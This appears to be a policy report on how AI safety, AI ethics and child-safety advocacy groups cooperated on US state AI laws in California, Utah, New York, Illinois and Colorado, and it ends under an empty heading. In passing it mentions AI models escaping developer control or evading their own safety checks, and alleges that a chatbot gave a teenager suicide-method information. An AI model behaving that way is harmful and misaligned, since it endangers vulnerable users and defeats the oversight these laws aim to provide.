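In 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Sneha Revanur, a high-school student in San Jose, read a 2016 ProPublica investigation which found that similar software labelled black people as likely to commit another crime at nearly twice the rate of white people. She and 15 other teenagers campaigned against the measure that summer under the name Encode Justice, as Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* recounts.

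*California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that 56% of voters rejected the proposition. EPIC, a privacy group, had its own objections to the software. It is hard to say how much the teenagers contributed, because the bail-bond industry had forced the referendum and wanted the same result.

In late 2021, Encode Justice was plainly an AI ethics group. It had about 250 members and wanted a federal ban on government use of facial recognition. Its homepage said that algorithms "are being used as tools of oppression", and its members talked about bias in housing, health care and policing.

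Little of this remained in its spring 2024 letter supporting SB 1047. The passage that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted covers testing before release, security against hackers, limits on dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release. In it, the group also assured legislators that the bill would not burden businesses that merely use AI tools. Those businesses include the employers and landlords that a law against algorithmic discrimination has to cover. The passage does not mention bias, though committee staff may have left out other parts of the letter.

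Encode's priorities therefore changed sometime between the end of 2021 and early 2024. The most obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in that period, which made many people more worried about advanced AI. The change may also have been less abrupt than it looks. Revanur told Mic in 2021 that these algorithms "are dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not". Since she already feared systems that work well, she would not have had to change her mind very much to fear more capable ones.

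Encode now calls itself a small advocacy team. Its website lists ten people, seven of them in Washington, and names four dangers: bioweapons, harm to children, the loss of individual liberty, and AI that escapes human control. None of its "recent wins" is about discrimination. They include three state frontier laws, the defeat of the moratorium, a federal law against deepfake pornography, and a statement of US policy that only a human may launch a nuclear weapon.

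Encode still addresses its original subject. In 2025 it signed letters to Congress that mentioned algorithmic discrimination, and another that called for human review of important automated decisions. But it seems to devote its staff time and sponsorships to other issues.

### Encode's funders and the OpenAI subpoenas

According to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a critical profile, the Omidyar Network paid for Encode's early work. Encode now names funders including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, a fund for young people working on technology, and two important funders of AI safety: the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a $250,000 grant for general support.

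Encode took on SB 1047 about a year before the institute published the grant in February 2025, so the dates give little support to the idea that safety money prompted Encode's change of agenda. Earlier gifts could have mattered, and money from safety funders may have made it easier for Encode to keep working on frontier AI bills once it had started.

OpenAI also had suspicions about who was funding its critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed Encode and several other non-profits that had criticised its restructuring. Encode had filed a court brief and helped lead a campaign to keep OpenAI under the control of its non-profit parent. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that Encode had sided with Musk in court and that it wanted to know whether he was behind the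 opposition. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies.

OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity outside the safety camp. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation that was not subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of intimidation. This shows some solidarity from outside the safety camp, but any advocacy group would be alarmed to see a company demand another group's correspondence, whatever its own view of frontier bills.

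### What the parents and young people want

The other groups worked on social media, or on children's welfare more generally, before they took up AI. Common Sense Media, best known for rating films, apps and games for families, wants companies to meet safety standards before they offer chatbots to minors. Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA) organises parents against products designed to keep children hooked. ParentsTogether campaigns on family issues. Design It For Us and the Young People's Alliance speak for young people themselves. Design It For Us focuses mainly on how online platforms are designed, while the Young People's Alliance covers a wider range of issues, including AI.

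Their aims overlap enough for them to lobby together. In March 2026, MAMA, ParentsTogether Action, Design It For Us, the Young People's Alliance and Encode signed a letter about HR 7757, a House bill on protecting young people online. Other signatories included a teachers' union, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which published the letter. The signatories complained that the House committee had removed or disclaimed every provision they had fought for, and asked it to match a stronger bill that had passed the Senate with 91 votes.

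Youth and child-safety groups differ more on subjects other than children. Common Sense Media links the two camps because it supported both SB 53 and AB 1018, while ParentsTogether registered support only for SB 53.

### Why chatbots became common ground

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about suicide methods. They testified before Congress in September. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Woolf that critics of AI had "two big buckets" of concerns, acute harms and existential threats. She then talked about the Raines and about children who turn to bots instead of their families.

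Safety groups had a reason beyond sympathy to take up the case. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, told his colleagues that OpenAI had rushed to beat a competitor by two weeks when it released the model Adam used, and had skipped its own safety procedures. Safety groups fear that companies racing each other will release a far more dangerous model in the same way. Fiefia's account is an accusation, but legislators can use it to explain that fear through one family's loss, without mentioning bioweapons.

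Both camps can also ask for similar remedies. Testing before release, outside audits and incident reports are as useful against a chatbot that encourages self-harm as against a model that helps with cyberattacks. The same company often makes both. Discrimination bills such as AB 1018, by contrast, have to cover landlords, hospitals and banks.

Child protection appeals to conservatives as well. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her first objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it would undo a law Texas had just passed to protect children. Many Republicans who would not vote for disparate-impact liability have voted for child-safety bills.

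### Utah's HB 286

Fiefia's bill, HB 286, is the clearest attempt to address catastrophic risk and child safety in one law. The 28 January version of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), applies its main duties to the same companies as SB 53 and defines "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk.

The half on catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53, including its thresholds for casualties and damage. The child safety half is new and covers chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors are likely to use. A child safety risk arises if the company's chatbot is likely to treat a minor in a way that would count, if a human did it, as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

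Each company would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan, much like SB 53's framework, and a child protection plan with nearly the same structure. It would also have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new model or putting one into its chatbot. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

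Incident reporting is the clearest example of what the combination would have added. Unlike SB 53, HB 286 would have required a report when a chatbot harmed a single teenager. The report would have been due within 15 days and would have gone to the same state office as reports of a model escaping its developer's control.

But the bill let companies decide what to put in their plans, as SB 53 does. Its child-protection duties applied only to frontier developers that run their own chatbots, so a small company offering companion bots built on someone else's model would not have been covered. The bill also did not address algorithmic discrimination.

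### Who backed it, and how it died

Fiefia introduced the bill with statements from two of SB 53's three sponsors, reprinted in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The Secure AI Project, a safety group, spoke of major risks from AI in general, while Encode's Adam Billen spoke about families, children and the lessons of social media. Two years earlier, Encode had argued for SB 1047 entirely on the basis of dangerous capabilities.

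The same announcement cites a survey in which 90% of Utah voters supported safety protocols to "manage critical risks and protect children". The question combined the two goals, so it is unclear which one voters had in mind. This weakens the evidence, but it may also be why supporters of frontier rules find the combination attractive.

*Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt came to speak for HB 286 at its hearing on 27 January. The Better Utah Institute, a progressive group, supported the bill, and an opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026) defended it with polling by the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Ten bereaved parents also asked Utah's leaders to pass it. The Daily Signal's *‘Social Media Murdered My Son’* reported that they blamed their children's deaths on online harms including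 drug sales, cyberbullying and sextortion as well as chatbots. Like the actors who backed SB 1047, some of the parents were supporting a bill that did not cover the harm they had suffered, since HB 286 would not have addressed drug dealing on social media.

A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously, but the White House opposed it. Its one-sentence memo of 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without offering changes that would make it acceptable.

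The bill may have stalled before the memo. Utah Public Radio places the memo a few days before the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside without a vote. But the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates that step to 5 February, a week before the memo. The White House could still have been responsible, because the private pressure on Fiefia had probably begun by then. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo had created enough confusion and disagreement to doom the bill.

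Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in protest in early March. In a single sentence, they defended state laws on "risks at leading AI labs" and on the protection of young people. HB 286 did not get a final vote.

The frontier half of the bill may not be why the child-safety half failed, since a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots alone appears to have failed too. In February, Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) found that the chatbot bill had cleared the House and was still moving quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* later reported that the session ended on 6 March with none of the state's AI bills passed.

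### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

In California, the children's groups had to decide how much they would accept from an AI company. In 2025, Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1018. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed it that October, and Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Newsom signed a milder chatbot bill, SB 243. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight had stopped supporting that bill because they thought it conceded too much to the industry, CalMatters reported.

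Common Sense Media then planned to put its rules to voters in a ballot measure. OpenAI prepared a competing measure that CalMatters found largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both, the measure with more votes would prevail. On 9 January 2026, the two organizations announced that they would back a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have amended the state constitution.

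Common Sense Media (2026) called the measure the strongest of its kind in the country. It would have required companies to check users' ages, offer parental controls, stop chatbots from simulating romance with minors or making them emotionally dependent, and pay for independent audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and the sale of their data without parental consent. The attorney general would have enforced it.

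Common Sense Media had given up a ban on phones in schools and a right for families to sue major AI companies, both of which were in its original version, according to a news report carried by MEXC. The same report says OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get the joint measure onto the ballot. The compromise was defensible, because a fight between rival measures could easily have left California with the weaker one. But OpenAI was being sued over a teenager's death at the time, and the right to sue was the provision it had most reason to want removed.

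Other groups objected quickly. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy said the measure would shield companies from accountability. In March, EPIC joined child-safety and technology-policy groups in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC (2026) said that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue over harm, and that companies responsible for such harm should not write the rules. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

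The campaign had changed course by the time of that letter. The encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* says that Common Sense Media met its critics in February, and that the partners then put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. The new Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked children's groups to endorse its priorities. Some of them hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for the coalition, and at least two left when they found out. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" after the discovery, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

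### The law that replaced the ballot measure

Bauer-Kahan, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla proposed a bill on the subject, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. In *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (26 March 2026), Common Sense Media's head, James Steyer, praised the three for "doing what the industry has refused to do".

The law keeps much of the ballot measure, including age checks, parental controls and independent audits. It also restores a right for families to sue, at least when a company breaks the rules on crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings or harmful outputs, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Companies must assess the risks before releasing a new companion chatbot and have a way to report incidents. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts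 Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, children may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings.

AB 1064 would have kept a chatbot from children if it could foreseeably harm them. Adam's Law is less strict on this point and calls for companies to take reasonable measures to prevent harm.

SB 1119 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. OpenAI publicly supported it that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law includes a right to sue, which was missing from the measure the company had agreed to eight months earlier. The critics of that deal therefore got more than Common Sense Media had been willing to accept, although the threat of a well-funded ballot measure may have helped prompt the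 legislature to act.

### Merging the agendas, or replacing one of them

Utah's bill supports the view that these groups are bringing the two agendas together. The Secure AI Project endorsed rules against a harm that children already suffer, and parents and child-safety advocates endorsed a bill that also covered loss of control. SB 1047 and SB 53 had nothing comparable. Adam's Law is only about children, but safety groups have wanted its methods (risk assessments, audits and incident reports) for frontier models since 2024.

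However, "present harm" here means harm to children from chatbots. Neither HB 286 nor Adam's Law deals with software that rejects black tenants or fires workers. Encode has shifted furthest toward child safety, since it once campaigned on that other kind of harm and its website now mentions children instead. If a safety group can satisfy its critics by supporting a child-safety bill, it has less reason to take on the harder and less popular work of fighting discrimination.

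The evidence that child safety has displaced bias is stronger within Encode than in Sacramento. Bauer-Kahan was an author of both Adam's Law and AB 1018. In the same session, Adam's Law passed almost unanimously and AB 1018 died, even after she had removed its duty to test for bias. But AB 1018 had been in trouble for years before Adam Raine was publicly known. California also passed the "No Robo Bosses Act" that session, so the attention to children did not stop every law on automated decisions.

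Child-safety laws are also the easiest for opponents of state AI laws to exempt from a federal ban. Cruz and Blackburn exempted them in their short-lived deal of June 2025. The parents' groups make the coalition much broader and more popular, but they could lose their main reason to fight a federal ban if it spared child-safety laws.

### Results on the five tests

- *Breadth:* passed. Safety groups, bereaved parents, a progressive group and Republican legislators all backed HB 286. No racial-justice group was prominent among its supporters.
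- *Reciprocity:* passed between safety groups and children's groups, who supported each other's demands in Utah. It is not shown for the AI ethics camp, whose main subject, discrimination, was missing from the bill.
- *Cost:* mixed. Common Sense Media first accepted a deal that gave up families' right to sue, while EPIC and other groups opposed it. None of them had to give up a benefit for the sake of the AI safety camp, so this says more about the children's groups than about the two camps.
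- *Shared content:* passed on paper. HB 286 contained enforceable duties on both catastrophic risk and harm to children, but it never became law. Adam's Law covers only children.
- *Persistence:* open. Encode and the children's groups went on working together after the moratorium failed, but the White House was still fighting state AI laws. HB 286 itself brought the two agendas together for only a few weeks.

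## Frontier laws in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing frontier laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Only parts of California's coalition reappeared. In New York, parents, an arts organisation and a tech accountability group campaigned for the RAISE Act alongside supporters of AI safety. In Illinois, the most prominent supporters were a safety group and two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI ethics groups do not appear to have been prominent in either campaign, though there is less evidence than for California.

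### The bill New York passed

Alex Bores, a Democratic New York assemblyman from Manhattan, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both houses passed it in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. It would have required only the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, test their models for extreme risks, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. SB 1047 had contained a similar rule, but SB 53 did not.

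A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes the following year. These changes, called chapter amendments, make it worthwhile to bargain over a bill months after the final vote. Hochul received the RAISE Act on 9 December. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, the post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* suggested that she might be using the late date to negotiate the bill "down to parity with SB 53", and the result was close to that.

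| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act after the governor's changes | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | revenue over $500 million | revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
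| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | yes | no | no |

New York kept its deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days. The changes also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But they cut the fines by 90% and removed the only rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

### Parents and dancers

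On 12 December, three days after the bill reached Hochul, more than 150 parents asked her to sign it without changes (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had also supported SB 53, published their letter. Some of the parents had lost children to harm from chatbots or social media. The parents wrote that social media companies had often known their products were harming young people and had done nothing. They argued that AI companies could likewise keep dangerous failures secret unless required by law to report them.

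The letter singled out the ban on releasing dangerous models as crucial and gave three examples of models a company would have to hold back: one that helps make bioweapons, one that evades its own safety checks, and one that encourages minors to harm themselves. The last example overstates the bill's scope. The June text concerned disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of damage, so it would not normally have covered a chatbot that drove one teenager to suicide. Some of the actors who backed SB 1047 and the bereaved parents who backed Utah's HB 286 had made much the same mistake.

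The New York parents also named the bill's real subjects. They had a practical reason to care about them, because companies were building their most advanced models into products that millions of minors use, and a company that had to test a model for extreme dangers might also notice smaller ones. Hochul's changes removed the ban that the parents had called crucial.

Arts workers also took an interest. Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025), an alert from a service organisation for the city's dancers, presented the bill as a step towards protecting "cultural and other workers". It said the act required third-party audits, which the current law does not. Like the performers' union SAG-AFTRA in 2024, Dance/NYC seems to have valued a frontier bill mainly for the laws that might follow it.

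Encode, a safety group, counts three state frontier laws among its recent wins, presumably those of California, New York and Illinois. The RAISE Act's public supporters therefore included a safety group, a tech accountability group, parents and an arts organisation. This coalition resembles the one that formed around SB 1047 in its last three weeks, but with fewer famous names.

The opponents were familiar too. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules, punish developers for what criminals do with their products, and violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. The parents wrote that an AI industry super PAC had started a large campaign against the bill. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

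### New York's discrimination bills

New York also had bills similar to California's AB 1018. Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York AI Act would have barred algorithmic discrimination, required independent audits of software that makes important decisions about people, and let people sue over violations. Bores's New York AI Consumer Protection Act, introduced in January 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Neither bill had become law when Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

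Bores was therefore working on both kinds of harm, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was in California. His own discrimination bill is modest evidence that he was committed to the ethics camp's aims, because New York legislators introduce thousands of bills each session and most never advance. It is unclear whether he also supported Gonzalez's bill, or whether the safety groups supported either one. The safety groups' positions would be better evidence of the relationship between the camps than anything one legislator did.

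New York's legislative committees do not print lists of supporters, so it is hard to make a comparison there like the one between SB 53 and AB 1018. The parents' letter does not fill the gap, because its signatories were individuals. Two of the state's best-known organisations in this field, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, have long campaigned against facial recognition and other police surveillance. Even if both stayed out of the debate over the RAISE Act, that would not show they disliked it, because bioweapons and models that escape human control are well outside their usual work.

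### Sixteen days in Springfield

SB 315 moved much faster. The Illinois Senate's president filed it in January 2025 as a placeholder, as is common in Illinois. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the text on frontier AI as an amendment on 11 May 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, sixteen days after the text appeared. A coalition therefore had far less time to grow than the SB 53 coalition had in California.

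The main negotiation had taken place earlier and mostly in private. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, and private talks that involved OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital.

One of the bills that lost out was HB 4705, by Representative Daniel Didech. Like Utah's HB 286, it combined frontier safety with the protection of children. Large AI companies would have had to report safety incidents involving children to the attorney general and keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Edly-Allen had introduced a Senate version before she switched to SB 315. She told Moore that "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations had led her to change course, without saying whose red lines they were. They were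 probably not Anthropic's, since the company supported HB 4705. Didech then became SB 315's lead sponsor in the House. (In Illinois a sponsor is a legislator.)

The Illinois Senate Democrats said their wider package of eight bills covered consumer protection, data privacy, child safety and transparency in schools. The package therefore addressed present harms, but in separate bills. Senator Bill Cunningham, who led the package, told Capitol News Illinois he hoped to join California and New York in setting a "de facto national standard", according to CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. He estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market.

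Illinois has witness slips, which are similar to California's registered support. The ACLU of Illinois' *Illinois Witness Slip FAQ* explains that a slip records the position of a person or organisation on a bill, and that anyone can file one online without an account. Filing a slip therefore takes even less effort than sending a letter. Press reports of hearings name only the people who spoke or issued statements, so they leave out any civil-rights group or union that only filed a slip.

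None of the bill's few named supporters belongs to the AI ethics camp. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it, as did Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which was one of SB 53's three sponsors. Wisor told senators that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The Transparency Coalition, which had helped organise state lawmakers against the federal moratorium in 2025, also supported the law.

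### The fight over audits

SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state law to require this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 in September 2025.

The industry groups that opposed SB 315 mostly accepted its aims but objected to its audits. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026) quotes one opponent saying the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist". TechNet, a trade association, objected that private firms would have to make subjective judgements without national standards or certification. California's Chamber of Commerce had also cited the shortage of auditors when it opposed the bias audits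 in AB 1018, so AI ethics and AI safety groups had both faced much the same objection.

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, made a weaker argument. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said that audits would take money from young companies with few or no lawyers. But the audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that $500 million will soon be "not that much money" in the AI business (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). He also complained that Illinois was leaving the framework shared by the other two states.

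NetChoice also made that complaint. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) told a House committee on 26 May that the audit rule was impossible to meet on the bill's timetable. A week later, Bos asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike the audits, and disputed the claim that it matched the laws in California and New York. By June 2026, NetChoice was using the milder requirements of New York's RAISE Act, which it had asked Hochul to veto months earlier, as an argument against the Illinois bill.

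John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, asked in committee whether his next-door neighbour could qualify as an auditor. Amendments in the following days set out who may do the audits and what they must examine, protected trade secrets, and delayed the audit requirement until 2028. The amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic. Curran later added his name to the bill. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, Didech said he was satisfied that enough firms could do the audits, from small specialists to the large international accountancies.

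Arnold and Toner thought audits were the demand that the ethics and safety camps could most easily share. In Illinois, a safety group won an audit requirement with help from the companies that will be audited. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan for preventing catastrophes, so a company whose model treats black applicants unfairly could easily pass. Critics objected that the law exempts some safety reports and audit materials from the state's public-records law. Supporters answered that publishing them could expose trade secrets and cybersecurity weaknesses.

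### When companies become allies

In 2024 Anthropic stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, and OpenAI opposed it. Two years later both supported a state frontier law with mandatory audits. OpenAI told Moore that it would prefer national standards, but that similar laws in three large states were creating a nationwide approach in the meantime. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little if its rivals must do the same, and three matching laws are easier to follow than three different ones.

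Company support for frontier laws may weaken the alliance between AI safety and AI ethics groups. A safety group that can pass a frontier law with the leading companies on its side has less need for unions and civil-rights groups, and AI ethics groups have reason to distrust a law that the main companies it regulates helped to shape. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, which studies the ethics and regulation of AI, called SB 315 a positive development but worried that "relatively modest baseline accountability standards" could become the long-term norm. The new areas of agreement between safety groups and AI companies are narrow, however. Companies that accept audits of their plans have not agreed to liability for harm, and the Illinois amendments made clear that SB 315 creates none.

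One clause in the Illinois law could hurt the ethics camp. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the law overrides local rules and reserves AI regulation to the state. If courts read the clause that broadly, Chicago could not pass its own rules on biased decision software. Cities have been useful to AI ethics groups before. New York City, for example, has enforced a local law requiring bias audits of hiring software since 2023. It is unknown whether the Secure AI Project wanted the clause or only tolerated it, but the clause is in tension with the safety camp's opposition to federal preemption.

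### Illinois's law on AI in hiring

Illinois dealt with AI in hiring two years before it dealt with frontier models. HB 3773, passed in 2024, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in recruitment, promotion, dismissal and other employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for such groups, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* (2024). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Because the law covers discriminatory effects, it creates the disparate-impact liability that many conservatives reject.

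LegiScan's *IL HB3773* (2024) lists 11 Democrats and no Republicans as sponsors of the hiring law. SB 315 has more than 80 sponsors, including 11 Republicans, among them the party's leaders in both chambers. Republicans were evidently more comfortable with preventing mass-casualty attacks than with policing unequal outcomes. That gives safety groups access to legislators whom the ethics camp has trouble reaching, but only if the safety groups keep discrimination out of their bills. Some of the SB 315 sponsorships mean little, since most of the House sponsors added their names on the day of the vote, when the bill was certain to pass.

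It is less clear which organisations supported the hiring law, so the two coalitions cannot be compared name by name as in California. Safety groups that were not involved could fairly say they were not working in Springfield in 2024. Because the hiring law had already been enacted, it did not have to compete with SB 315 for the governor's attention, and the ethics camp had nothing to trade for its support.

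### Nineteen million dollars in Manhattan

While Illinois was finishing SB 315, Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Two political spending networks opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary. One, Leading the Future, opposes most state regulation of AI, and its funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, supports AI safeguards and has ties to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026.

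Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, and Public First spent heavily to elect him. He lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. In *The Flood*, Leicht puts spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million and thinks the fight raised Bores's profile and drew national attention to the industry's election spending, but achieved little else. Lasher had been the favourite from the start, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

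It is unclear whether unions and civil-rights groups sided with Bores. Endorsements would reveal little about whether they shared the safety groups' aims, because a union chooses between two Democrats in Manhattan based on wages, housing and its history with each. A civil-rights group might have backed Bores because it had come to share those aims, or because it liked his discrimination bill or disliked Leading the Future. Many civil-rights groups are charities, which American law bars from backing candidates.

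Their attitude to money from the AI industry may matter more in the long run. Leicht expects this money to become plentiful, because employees of the leading AI companies will become very rich once the companies go public, and many of them care about safety. He suggests that a left-wing populist might like the argument about catastrophic risk and still refuse to deal with groups tied to AI companies. Civil-rights and labour groups could easily feel the same. In New York, people and companies in the AI business funded both sides of the contest, which is unlikely to reassure people who think those companies already have too much power.

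The best indirect evidence comes from the children's groups in California that left a coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it. They objected partly because the funding was secret, whereas Anthropic's gift to Public First was public. Unions and civil-rights groups had signed letters with ARI in 2025, before that gift, and the gift did not stop ARI from campaigning against federal preemption in 2026. These groups may therefore care less about who the donor is than about what the recipient does.

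Leicht worries about influence in the other direction. He writes that the safety camp has tied itself so closely to unions and child-safety groups that its champions risk acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He admits he is biased, because he favours a deal on preemption that those allies would reject. But if he is right about how close these ties are, the partnership somewhat limits the safety camp's freedom to bargain. Illinois is a partial counterexample, because a safety group there reached a deal alongside AI companies with no obvious help from labour.

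### Results on the five tests

- *Breadth:* passed in New York, where parents, an arts organisation and a tech accountability group joined the campaign for the RAISE Act. Not shown in Illinois, where the new supporters were mainly the companies that the law regulates.
- *Reciprocity:* open. Bores wrote a frontier bill and a discrimination bill, but he is a legislator. The positions of the safety groups on New York's discrimination bills are unclear, and Illinois passed its hiring law before the safety groups were active there.
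- *Cost:* open. Nobody is known to have offered the safety groups a choice between the RAISE Act and the ethics camp's bills. In Illinois, the duties to protect children and possibly the power of cities to regulate AI were lost on the way to SB 315, but it is not known whether a safety group could have saved either.
- *Shared content:* failed. Both laws deal with catastrophic risk alone. Illinois's audits have the form that both camps wanted, but they do not cover discrimination, and the child-protection duties of HB 4705 did not survive the negotiations.
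- *Persistence:* partly passed in New York, because the Tech Oversight Project supported a second frontier law within months of SB 53. In Illinois there was little cooperation to continue. The Trump administration was threatening state AI laws throughout, though OpenAI and Anthropic, which the camps might once have opposed together, supported SB 315.

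## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and the executive order against it

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), to address algorithmic discrimination. It became the AI ethics camp's best-known success in any state, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025, President Trump attacked it in an executive order that December, and the legislature replaced it with a much weaker law in May 2026. AI safety groups had no stake in the act, so defending it would have meant helping the ethics camp without advancing their own goals. The organisations known to have defended it work on civil rights, labour, privacy, consumer protection and the power of technology companies.

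### What the act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a school place, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the definition of algorithmic discrimination covered any unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability. The word "impact" meant a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

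A large employer that used software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to adopt a risk-management policy, assess the software's impact every year, and tell applicants about the software before using it. After rejecting someone, the employer would have had to explain the decision, let the applicant correct wrong information, and offer an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. If the employer found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general, who alone could enforce the act.

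### Objections from business and from the governor

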